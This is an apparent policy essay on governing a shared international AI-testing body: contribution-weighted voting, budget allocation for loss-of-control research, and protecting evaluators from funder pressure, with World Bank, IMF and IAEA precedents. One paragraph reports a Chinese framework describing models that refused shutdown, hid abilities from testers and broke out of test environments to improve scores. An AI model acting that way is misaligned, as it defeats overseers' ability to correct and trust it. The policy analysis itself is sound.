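Companies also pay much of the cost of a gigafactory. In the €4 billion example, the consortium pays 66% of the equipment costs and all of the running costs, but has no vote on EuroHPC's board. In return, it runs a business that can sell computing time. A testing body would have much less to sell, so companies might be more reluctant to pay without a vote.

They might also seek influence outside the board's votes. Industry associations attend EuroHPC's board as observers without votes, but they can appoint up to six of the twelve members of the group that helps draft its research priorities, taking into account their commitments to the joint undertaking. Since staff and advisers shape a research programme before any board sees it, a seat in that group may give more influence than a small vote share.

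### A European CERN for AI

In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution that would research trustworthy AI and eventually build advanced models. CFG estimates that it would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founders would include Britain, Canada and Switzerland, along with EU members and their closest partners.

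Under CFG's proposal, each country would have one representative on the governing board. CFG suggests that voting power could be "partly weighted" by investment and that major decisions could need a weighted supermajority. A footnote cites similar rules at several European institutions, including EuroHPC and the European Investment Bank. CFG doesn't say how large the weighted part should be. It also suggests strategic decisions could need a supermajority of both the full members and the founders, and leaves the percentage for the founders to negotiate.

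If the seven-member AI body distributed half its votes equally and half by contribution, the large funder would have 29.9% of the votes and each small funder 11.7%. Under a simple majority, the large funder would need two small funders to pass a proposal, and any five small funders could pass one without it. The large funder's Banzhaf power would be 45.5%, the same as its share of the money.

The founders could set the equal part anywhere between 18% and 65% of the votes without changing which groups of members could pass a proposal. The threshold would matter more. If half of the votes were divided equally and a decision needed two-thirds, the large funder would need four partners but would have no veto, because the six small funders would together have 70.1%. It would have a veto if a decision needed three-quarters.

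The EU's role is probably the plan's weakest point. CFG expects the EU budget to be one of the main sources of money, but the Commission might get only an extra seat for breaking ties. Exact ties are rare when votes depend on contributions, so the seat would have little effect. The EU has half of the votes at EuroHPC, which is a joint undertaking. CFG recommends the same legal form for its institution, partly because EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The Commission drafts the proposals for joint undertakings, and it would probably not propose one that used so much EU money and gave the Commission so little power.

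The coalition that Irgens and Hoos want could avoid this by writing its own treaty. CFG argues that a new intergovernmental organisation would take years to establish, which is too slow for AI. The choice is partly between starting quickly and being free to set the voting rules.

CFG also tries to prevent votes from deciding research priorities. The board would appoint the executive director, decide who could join and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. It would not run daily operations, and programme directors would have wide freedom over research. CFG worries that governments with much influence over programme funding would favour their own industries. It still wants politicians' representatives on the board, because it thinks a board that looked neutral would encourage hidden influence.

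This division is sensible, but the funding plan could undermine it. Companies could earmark money for programmes that suited them and receive part of the intellectual property. Countries that host computing centres might also pay for them directly. If this spending counted as investment in the institution, a government could gain votes by building a data centre at home.

### Access in proportion to contributions

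A third group of plans would leave out the United States and China. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, pool their computing, researchers and data to train frontier models. Their memo, which Hoos signed, leaves the choice of voting formula to the founding members.

In a note, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute money, computing, data or talent, "with licensing rights and access scaled accordingly". Members that contributed more would get more use of the results, but not necessarily more votes. They cite CERN's proportional contributions as a useful model, and CERN gives every member one vote.

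The EU's rule on computing time is similar, and a version of it could suit a testing body. Suppose the seven-member body again has $70 million for projects after its fixed costs. Dividing this in proportion to contributions would let the large funder choose $31.8 million of the work and each small funder $6.4 million. Two small funders worried about a risk that everyone else ignored could spend $12.7 million on it, whereas they might get nothing under weighted voting with a simple majority.

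But a body that divided all its project money this way would hardly have a common programme. Seven governments might order overlapping tests while none paid for the better testing methods they all needed. The body could instead divide perhaps a third of the project money by contribution and let the board vote on the rest.

The blueprint has no voting rule, which postpones what may be the hardest negotiation. Abecassis and colleagues want rapid decisions and warn against the long searches for consensus that have slowed earlier multinational projects. But governments that haven't agreed on how to vote generally need everyone's consent, so the omission could cause the same kind of delay. Still, nobody yet knows which countries would join or what they would contribute, and publishing a formula too early might deter some of them.

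A more basic objection is that these countries may be too far behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the United States had about 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the computers to run it would cost about $20.6 billion. They reply that the partnership could focus on promising research instead of matching American spending, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Even if the project never reached the frontier, it would train people and build useful infrastructure.

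The chips would still come mostly from American companies, at least at first, so the United States could have considerable influence over the project without funding it or holding any votes.

This objection is also the main disagreement with Forethought's plan. 15% of an American-led project may be the most that mid-sized countries can hope for, unless they can reach the frontier together, in which case accepting a permanent American majority looks like a mistake. A government needn't decide this in advance, because under Forethought's plan allies would form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, and one of the threats they could make is to start a rival programme. Even a moderately successful partnership could win its members more votes in a later project with the United States.

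| Plan | What votes would follow | Rule for important decisions | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Equity | Two-thirds of votes, and in the main text two-thirds of founders | Can buy equity but not vote |
| CFG | Partly investment | Weighted supermajority | Advise |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Founders would decide | Founders would decide | Possible suppliers of data |

### Shareholders, a monopoly and an evaluation consortium

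In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and governments, funds and individuals around the world could buy shares in them. This wouldn't require a new international organisation. If every share had one vote, voting power would very closely match the amount invested. But shareholders mostly elect directors and approve large transactions, not choose which risks a company tests for. A government with 2% of the shares would probably get more testing done by requiring it in law than by voting its shares.

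Some critics object that Bostrom's model would make founders and early investors enormously rich, even though these critics think they have made the world more dangerous. Supporters reply that governments could tax extreme gains, and that confiscating investments made under the existing rules would be unfair. Another concern is that new investment would speed up AI development. Governments could limit this by buying existing shares on the stock market, since that money goes to the previous owners, not the company.

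In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed almost the opposite, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. The proposal deliberately did not address whether this ban was politically feasible. The ban would make the voting rule even more important than in Forethought's plan, because a country that lost a vote would have no other legal project to join. Small countries would have good reason to refuse votes weighted by funding, while the United States and China would have good reason to refuse equal votes.

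The proposal closest to a shared AI safety body also dates from 2023, when Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested an international consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. They hoped it would bring in a wider range of evaluators, spread the work more sensibly and reduce perverse incentives.

Contribution-weighted voting would suit this consortium badly. Developers have the models and far more money than evaluators, so they could easily outvote the evaluators on how to test their own products. Requiring a majority of each group would prevent that, but it would have the same drawback as a separate chamber for companies. The consortium could instead let all members vote on shared costs and security, but let only evaluators vote on which tests to run. Developers would then pay for tests they couldn't choose, and some would probably refuse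 unless they were required to.

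## Whose AI risks a shared body would pursue

The governments most likely to fund a shared body all worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. They differ more on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop or correct it, and on harms to jobs, languages and rights. None publishes a ranking of AI risks with percentages, so comparing their priorities means relying on remits, research agendas and official lists. These are imperfect evidence because a government can list a risk and spend almost nothing on it.

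### What the likely funders say they will study

The American testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change follows a September order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Despite its name, the centre will focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It also looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems and resists foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Its remit doesn't mention loss of control, jobs or discrimination. Two of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March were about spreading the use of AI.

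The word "demonstrable" could greatly affect a budget. Testers can measure today whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous experiment, but they can't show in the same way that a future model will escape human control. A funder could therefore apply the American standard in good faith and vote to spend very little on loss of control. Applying the standard may already lead to different results, though, because models have begun to misbehave in ways that testers can observe. NIST has announced key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced systems.

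American priorities could also change with the centre's management. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, so cyber risks seem unlikely to become a lower priority.

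Britain's list is longer. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could be used to cure disease or to spread it), crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI that manipulates people. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government is well placed to reduce. When it wrote the agenda, it had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, and 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

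On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham put loss of control ahead of everything else. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the G20 to agree on: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but remained "highly uncertain".

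British spending may not match the speech. The latest budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office doesn't say how much will go to each. A week earlier, an attack that probably used AI tools had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. A government can believe loss of control is the gravest danger and still spend most of its money defending against cyberattacks, because they are already happening.

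The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies that sign it show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether their models pose other large-scale risks, including to fundamental rights. Separate rules in the Act cover much of the discrimination and surveillance involving AI, so the EU might vote for a testing budget that spends little on rights even though it cares about them a great deal.

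China has the broadest list of risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers biased and invented answers, illegal content, robots that injure people, and AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. One of its five principles is that AI must always remain under human control. The framework also counts other countries' export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, which the United States would be very unlikely to pay to investigate.

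The Chinese framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may follow it, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen says the 2025 version added risks to employment and ethics, and the new one focuses more on agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the earlier version useful evidence of how Chinese policy experts think, and a possible preview of technical standards. It is weaker evidence of what China would fund, since adding a risk to a non-binding list requires no spending. Still, the concern about losing control of AI seems serious. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic warned about this year, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

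India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use, bias and threats to national security. They also call for a risk assessment based on evidence of actual harm in India. Language is a practical safety problem in India because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with less training data. The African Union's 2024 strategy gives more attention to development, jobs, and how poorly AI systems represent African languages and cultures. Lower-income states don't form a single bloc, however. Kenya, for example, already belongs to the international network of testing institutes.

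| | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Work, language and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In CAISSI's remit | In CAISSI's remit | Not in the remit | Not in the remit |
| Britain | Research area | Research area | Research area, and the prime minister's main warning | Partly, through work on society and manipulation |
| EU code | Companies must assess | Companies must assess | Companies must assess | Companies must assess manipulation and consider rights |
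| China | Listed in the 2025 framework | Listed | Listed | Bias, jobs and ethics listed |
| India | Malicious use listed | Listed under national security | Listed | Bias and harm to vulnerable groups listed |

### Agreement on cyberattack, up to a point

Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to fund work on jointly. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Every likely funder has hospitals, banks and power grids to defend, and one country's method for testing hacking skill will usually work in another. If the funders all want to spend about the same amount on this risk, the voting rule will hardly affect that part of the budget.

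China and the United States could vote for the same cyber budget and still disagree about whose models to test. NIST lists American assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM. TC260 complains that the makers of closed models design their safety mechanisms alone and that outsiders struggle to check them. The strongest closed models are American.

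On loss of control, China's published position is closer to Britain's than to the American centre's remit, although Britain and the United States belong to the same testing network and China doesn't. This suggests that founders shouldn't assume governments will split along the usual diplomatic lines. Britain and China still might not vote together, because they would first have to trust each other with the results and might have very different research in mind.

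### Setting one percentage

The budget for loss of control is a good test of a voting rule because funders probably disagree about it most. In the eleven-vote example, suppose the large funder wants to spend 10% of the testing money on it, and the six small funders want 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. These figures are invented. Assume that each funder prefers whichever budget is closer to its own percentage.

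Under a simple majority of weighted votes, the result is 20%. Line up the votes from the lowest preferred percentage to the highest. The large funder's five votes come first, at 10%, and the next funder's vote, at 20%, brings the total to six of eleven. That funder is the weighted median, the member at which the running total passes one half. In symbols, the weighted median $m$ satisfies

$$\sum_{x_i < m} w_i < \frac{W}{2} < \sum_{x_i \le m} w_i$$

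where $x_i$ is the percentage that member $i$ prefers, $w_i$ is its number of votes and $W$ is the total number of votes.

A budget of 20% wins because no other percentage can beat it. If someone proposes 25%, the large funder and the funder that wants 20% vote against it, with six votes between them. If someone proposes 15%, all six small funders vote against it, also with six votes. The economist Duncan Black worked out the equal-vote version of this argument in 1948.

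With one vote per member, the median is the fourth of the seven, and the result is 40%. Weighting the votes therefore halves the budget for loss of control, from $44 million to $22 million of the $110 million.

The large funder doesn't get its 10%, because everyone else wants more. In this model, it gets exactly what it wants whenever at least one small funder wants less than it does and at least one wants more. If its preferred figure is equally likely to be in any of the seven places in the line, this happens five times in seven, which is also its Shapley-Shubik index. A large funder with moderate views is therefore more powerful than one with extreme views, even though both have five votes.

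If the large funder raised its payment by $20 million to $70 million, it would have 7 of 13 votes and could set the figure at 10% on its own. Spending on loss of control would then fall from $22 million to $13 million, even though the total budget had grown.

Funders could also avoid a vote by each earmarking its own money as it prefers. The large funder would then provide $5 million for work on loss of control, and the small ones would together provide $27 million. The total would be $32 million, or 29% of the budget.

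But that assumes the funders ignore one another. A funder that wants a total of 10% has no reason to add $5 million once others have provided $27 million. If they all adjust, those that want less than the total give nothing to loss of control, and those that want more give everything they have. The four small funders that want 40% or more would each commit their full $10 million, so the total would settle at $40 million, or 36%. This is close to the equal-vote result, even though the large funder controls 45% of the money.

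Weighted votes can also lead to more caution. Suppose the large funder wants 70% and the others want 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The running total of votes then passes one half at the funder that wants 60%, so the result is 60%, compared with 40% under equal votes.

| Large funder | Weighted majority | Equal votes | Earmarks, each following its own preference | Earmarks, each adjusting to the others |
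|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 11 votes, wants 10% | 20% | 40% | 29% | 36% |
| 7 of 13 votes, wants 10% | 10% | 40% | 26% | 31% |
| 5 of 11 votes, wants 70% | 60% | 40% | 51% | 55% |

A campaigner who cares only about loss of control should therefore want to know who the largest funder will be before taking a position on weighted voting. Basing that position on the funder's current government is risky, because the country keeps its votes when its government changes. An administration that wants 70% of spending to go to loss of control can lose an election to one that wants 10%.

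### Budgets that nobody can change

In this model, rules that protect small funders make it harder to change whatever budget the body already has. With a two-thirds threshold, a proposal needs eight of the eleven votes. In the earlier case where the large funder wants 10%, it can block any increase once the budget has reached 10%, since the other six funders have only six votes. To pass a cut, it needs three small funders to add to its own five votes. The third most willing small funder wants 40%, so it won't support a cut if the budget is already at 40% or below. Any starting budget from 10% to 40% therefore stays where it is.

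The double majority of six votes and four members narrows this range. The six small funders can now raise the budget without the large one, but only if they all agree, and the one that wants 20% will not agree to more than that. A cut still needs the large funder and three others. Any starting budget from 20% to 40% therefore does not change.

| Rule | Large funder wants 10% | Large funder wants 70% |
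|---|---|---|
| Simple weighted majority | Moves to 20% | Moves to 60% |
| Two-thirds of votes | Stuck anywhere from 10% to 40% | Stuck anywhere from 40% to 70% |
| Double majority | Stuck anywhere from 20% to 40% | Stuck anywhere from 40% to 60% |
| Unanimity | Stuck anywhere from 10% to 70% | Stuck anywhere from 10% to 70% |

The founding budget therefore matters more than the choice between these protections. If the founding budget gave small funders 10%, a two-thirds threshold would leave them worse off than a simple weighted majority, which would give them 20%. If it gave them 40%, the same threshold would protect everything they could have won under equal votes. Negotiators who accept a higher threshold as a concession and leave the founding budget for later may be giving up the more valuable term.

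A stuck budget can also fail to reflect new evidence. Suppose a serious incident persuades every small funder to want 20 percentage points more for loss of control, while the large funder still wants 10%. Under the two-thirds rule, a budget of 15% can't rise unless the large funder changes its mind. Under a double majority, it could rise to at least 40%, because even the least worried small funder would now want that much.

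The founders could make the first allocation expire after two or three years, but they would still need to decide what happens if members can't agree on a new one. If the default gave each funder control of its own share of the money, the budget in the original case would be between 29% and 36%. The large funder might prefer that to a permanent budget of 40%, and the small funders might prefer it to 20%.

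### Who writes the proposal

When a budget can change, the result may depend heavily on who writes the proposal. Suppose the body starts at 60%, needs a two-thirds majority, and lets one member make a single offer that the others must accept or reject. The large funder can propose 21%. The funders that want 20% and 30% accept, and so does the funder that wants 40%, because 21% is slightly closer to 40% than 60% is. The proposal passes with eight votes, and the new budget is low enough that nobody can change it afterward.

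If the funder that wants 40% writes the proposal, it can propose 40%. The large funder and the funders that want 20% and 30% all prefer that to 60%, and their seven votes plus the proposer's one make eight. If the funder that wants 70% has the right to propose, it makes no proposal and the budget stays at 60%. The budget for loss of control is therefore $23 million, $44 million or $66 million depending on who can make the proposal, even though the votes, preferences and threshold are the same in each case.

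Letting members amend the proposal would weaken this power, because the funder that wants 40% could counter an offer of 21% with its own.

### Three risks and no stable winner

A simple weighted majority vote has a clear winner when the board has only one percentage to set, but it may have none when there are three or more risks. Suppose the risks are cyberattack, loss of control, and harms to language and rights, and the board must choose between three budgets, each of which spends 80% on a different risk and 10% on each of the other two.

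| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large funder (5 votes) | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Language and rights |
| Three small funders (3 votes) | Language and rights | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
| Other three small funders (3 votes) | Loss of control | Language and rights | Cyberattack |

The cyber budget beats the loss-of-control budget by eight votes to three, and the loss-of-control budget beats the language budget by the same margin. But the language budget beats the cyber budget by six to five. So whichever budget the board adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others.

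If the board compares two budgets and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. A chair who wants the cyber budget can put language against loss of control first. Loss of control wins that vote and then loses to cyber. The three members that most want loss of control can prevent this if they foresee it. They like cyber least, and language can beat it in the second round, so they could vote for language in the first. A chair who expected this could choose a different order.

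One vote per member and the double majority both produce the same cycle, so weighted votes don't cause the problem. A two-thirds threshold ends the cycle, but only because the language budget's six votes no longer defeat the cyber budget. No alternative can then defeat the large funder's first choice. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a more general result for majority voting on several issues at once. When there is no stable winner, someone who controls the order of votes can often lead the members to almost any outcome, at least if the members vote for what they prefer at each step.

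Real boards rarely keep changing their decisions like this, because members bargain over a whole package and get tired of reopening it. The example is still a reason to worry about who chairs the budget meeting, so the founders could fix the order of votes in advance or rotate the chair.

They could also have the board vote on each risk separately. Suppose every funder wants to spend 60% on its first choice, 30% on its second and 10% on its third. The weighted median is then 30% for each of the three risks, which adds up to only 90%. If the board votes on two risks and gives the remainder to the third, that risk gets 40%, so the order of the votes matters again. Scaling each figure up to a third would avoid this, or the director could keep the spare $11 million for unforeseen dangers.

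### People who pay nothing

These calculations count only members' preferences. Most people exposed to AI risks live in countries that might contribute nothing to a shared body. Harm to a farmer whose bank loses its records in a cyberattack, or to a patient who gets dangerous medical advice in Amharic, would count only if a funder cared about it.

Countries that fund the body have a reasonable case for deciding which risks it pursues. Governments answer to their own taxpayers, and a parliament that can't influence how its money is spent may stop providing it. Countries that don't pay can still use whatever the body publishes, so they will usually be better off than if it didn't exist. Letting them vote without paying would also tempt small funders to stop contributing. And countries that host AI developers can act on the body's findings directly, which most others can't do.

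One argument against weighting votes by contribution is that payments are a poor measure of exposure. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if its government counts only harm to its own citizens, it will ignore most of the damage from a worldwide catastrophe, however much it pays towards preventing one. Payments also measure concern poorly, because a poor country could care just as much as a rich one and have no chance of buying a vote. For a country with a $10 billion economy, giving about $17,000 takes the same share of national income as giving $50 million does for one with a $30 trillion economy.

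Payers may also have conflicts of interest. A factory may have to pay for monitoring its pollution, but few people think it should therefore choose which chemicals to measure. NIST describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact within the US government, and CAISI also evaluates the industry's models. This dual role can help testers get access, but it is also a reason not to let the home government of the leading developers choose every test.

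The argument for weighting votes by contribution is stronger for some decisions than for others. No one else should be able to make funders spend $150 million when they promised $110 million. But that doesn't mean funders alone should decide which risks the project addresses, particularly when those risks come from their own companies and fall largely on other people.

Seats for countries that pay nothing could correct this, but the effect depends on what those countries want. In the original case, the large funder wants 10% for loss of control and the weighted median is 20%. If two non-paying countries get seats with one vote each and both want at least 30%, the median rises to 30% and spending on loss of control rises by $11 million. If both would rather spend everything on language, jobs and rights, the median falls to 10%, which is what the large funder wanted, even though the seats were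 meant to protect non-paying countries against it.

Those countries may be right about their own needs, so that isn't an argument against the seats. But people who want fairer representation and people who want more work on catastrophic risks may be asking for different things. Even governments with seats may represent their own citizens badly, and no government votes on behalf of people not yet born, who would lose the most if humanity never recovered from a catastrophe.

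Britain has offered more limited help by opening its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A shared body could do the same and let non-paying countries request tests in their own languages. This would cost much less than giving them a say over the whole budget, and large funders would probably accept it more readily. But these countries would still depend on others to decide whether their risks are worth spending money on.

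## Keeping evaluation findings independent of the funders

Funders can reasonably vote on how much to spend on studying loss of control, but a vote can't settle whether a particular model tries to avoid being shut down. Funders may still want to influence the finding, because the largest funder of a shared body could be a country that is home to the companies the body tests, or one of those companies. A bad result could reduce foreign sales for the country's leading AI company and embarrass the government that promotes it. Rival funders would gain from the same result, so they aren't neutral either.

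Chatham House warns that large technology firms could capture a CERN for AI because they have so much more money and expertise than public bodies. It also thinks that an intergovernmental organisation, with the legal immunities its treaty provides, can resist political pressure better than a national laboratory. But these immunities mostly protect the organisation from courts and police in the host country, and do little to protect it from pressure by members of its own board.

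### Which decisions votes should reach

Voting is most justified for deciding what to test, because funders disagree about which risks matter and no technical answer will settle that. But a board that can pick individual models can protect one by never testing it. The board could instead vote on risks and budgets, while a written rule determined which models to test. For example, the rule could cover every new model trained with more than a set amount of computing.

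Funders shouldn't vote on what a test found. The main argument for letting them is that most findings involve judgement as well as measurement. Suppose novices complete 30% of a dangerous laboratory procedure using ordinary web searches and 42% with a model's help. Someone has to judge whether an increase of 12 percentage points is serious, and governments that have to act on that judgement may want to make it themselves. They could do so before the test. If the board decides in January that an increase of 10 points is serious, and the testers report 12 points in June, the funders have set the standard without knowing which country's company it would hurt.

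Publication is harder to keep independent, because funders who can withhold details that would help attackers can also hide an embarrassing result. Funders should probably be able to vote to delay or shorten a report, but never to suppress it.

### How China kept its ranking

*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared about it a great deal. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale gave the Bank's board the results of its inquiry, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The firm had reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

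China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. In October 2017 the final draft of the next edition put it 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved more. At the time, the Bank's leaders were trying to persuade members to put in more capital, and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. The next idea was to count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but making the same change for other countries would have raised them too. A senior director then recommended publishing the real figures with an explanation.

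Instead, a few of the report's managers looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. China's score rose by almost a point, which put the country back at 78th.

Machen and colleagues blamed pressure from Kim's aides, and from Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov. They found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Djankov denied any role in revising the report, but the investigators did not believe him. Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board kept her on after its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021).

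A draft of the 2020 edition listed Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second, until staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it first. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the report measured. Azerbaijan lost almost two points and its place among the most improved countries after Djankov told staff not to count three of its reforms. He suspected its government of influencing the local businesses that supplied the data.

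None of this required a member to use its votes. China held 5.3% of the Bank's subscribed capital and Saudi Arabia 2.7%, according to the business news site Verdict. According to the investigators, the pressure came from managers who wanted something from a member, so a rule keeping the board away from findings wouldn't have stopped it. An AI body should therefore not let the person who raises its money supervise its testers. Azerbaijan's case differs because one manager's suspicions seem to explain it, and written procedures would have helped more there than independence from funders.

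The changes to the three Chinese data points are the most worrying part for AI testing. The managers chose each change because it was arguable. A model evaluation involves dozens of similar choices, such as how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and how strictly to mark. Testers could use these choices to change a result substantially without inventing any scores. Fixing the method before the first run, and logging every later change with a reason, would make this much harder.

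Staff changed China's data in October 2017, but nobody reported the problem internally until June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many staff feared retaliation. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. Testers on loan from a funder's government would be in a similar position.

The World Bank (2021) ended its Doing Business report. It promised to publish the raw data and calculations behind the replacement so that outsiders could reproduce the scores, according to Creamer Media's *World Bank project to produce open-access investment climate reports for 180 countries* (2023). An AI evaluation body could publish the same material for much of its work, but not for a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus.

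### Watchdogs that answer to a board

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviews the Fund's own policies and loans. The office's *Terms of Reference* limit its director to a single six-year term, which the Executive Board can extend by at most a year, and bar the director from joining the regular staff afterwards. Most of the office's staff come from outside the Fund. The director chooses what to evaluate, and the office alone writes the reports. There is a strong presumption that it will publish them promptly, with replies from management and others.

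This arrangement seems to work reasonably well. In June 2026 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published an evaluation that called for the Fund to pay more attention to climate change, although the US administration is hostile to climate action. Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) says most of the Fund's directors supported the climate work, and only "a few" questioned whether it crowded out the core mandate.

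The weak point of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office is a clause telling it to avoid interfering with current programmes. In 2015, when the office planned to evaluate the IMF's 2010 loan to Greece, several directors and senior officials objected because a later Greek loan was still running. The office went ahead but had trouble getting documents. Staff had prepared many of them outside the usual channels, and some arrived only after a draft of the evaluation was circulating. The office couldn't always work out who had made a decision. García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024), in *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, still regard the clause as a problem, because someone could argue that all of the IMF's work is ongoing. An AI company could argue the same about its work on a model it updates every month.

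The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. Its three members serve nonrenewable five-year terms and report only to the Bank's board, according to the Inspection Panel's *Meet the Panel*. The board can remove them only for cause, while the IMF's board can dismiss its evaluation director at any time. By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries (Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, 2026). Governments can still limit the Panel's powers. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* reports that some borrowers the Panel had investigated, such as India, apparently resisted strengthening it.

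A much more serious failure happened in June 2026 at a sister office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private investment. After a years-long investigation of IFC-backed lenders in Cambodia, the office had concluded that the IFC broke its own policies and that this contributed to harm to borrowers. The board of the IFC (2026) approved help for the 18 people who had complained, but declared that there had been "no policy noncompliance". Janine Ferretti, the head of the office, announced her resignation the next day.

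In July the IFC board told the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) to suspend its open cases on consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones, according to the CAO's *IFC Board Decision on CAO Cases Relating to Financial Consumer Protection* (2026). By then the board had also overruled a finding.

IFC managers had a reasonable argument that the policies in question didn't cover microfinance. On that view, the board was interpreting a rule without disputing the facts. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) calls the decision unprecedented and likely to let the board ignore other inconvenient findings. Even if the managers were right, the board decided what the rule meant after it knew the investigators' findings. But the investigators' 142-page report is public, as Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia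 World Bank’s IFC Rejects Microfinance Harm Findings* (2026) notes, so anyone can check their reasoning.

Two weeks before the Cambodian decision, the board had agreed to merge the Inspection Panel and the Ombudsman into one office. The World Bank (2026) says the new office will be independent of management and report directly to the boards. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), a campaigner complains that the board approved the merger before anyone had written the new office's policy.

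These offices are well protected from management but much less so from the board. That priority is sensible when staff are judging other staff's loans. In an AI body, the members with the most to hide would sit on the board, so copying either institution's rules would leave evaluators with too little protection from the greater threat.

### Inspectors, climate scientists and advisers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates fact-finding from decisions about consequences. Its inspectors check whether countries are using nuclear material as they have declared, and its director general reports their findings to a board of 35 governments. The board then decides whether a country has failed to comply and whether to tell the UN Security Council. In 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but the board didn't formally find Iran non-compliant until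 September 2005, partly because European governments were negotiating with it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that it had conducted undeclared experiments. The board never formally found it non-compliant, though the quantities of nuclear material were small and South Korea cooperated.

The board's treatment of the two countries was political, but the board didn't change the inspectors' measurements. This is probably the best available model for an AI body. Its weakness is that a country can refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023.

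Governments are more closely involved at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its long reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to check that it still matches the chapters. In 2014 governments removed graphs showing emissions by country income group from one summary. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

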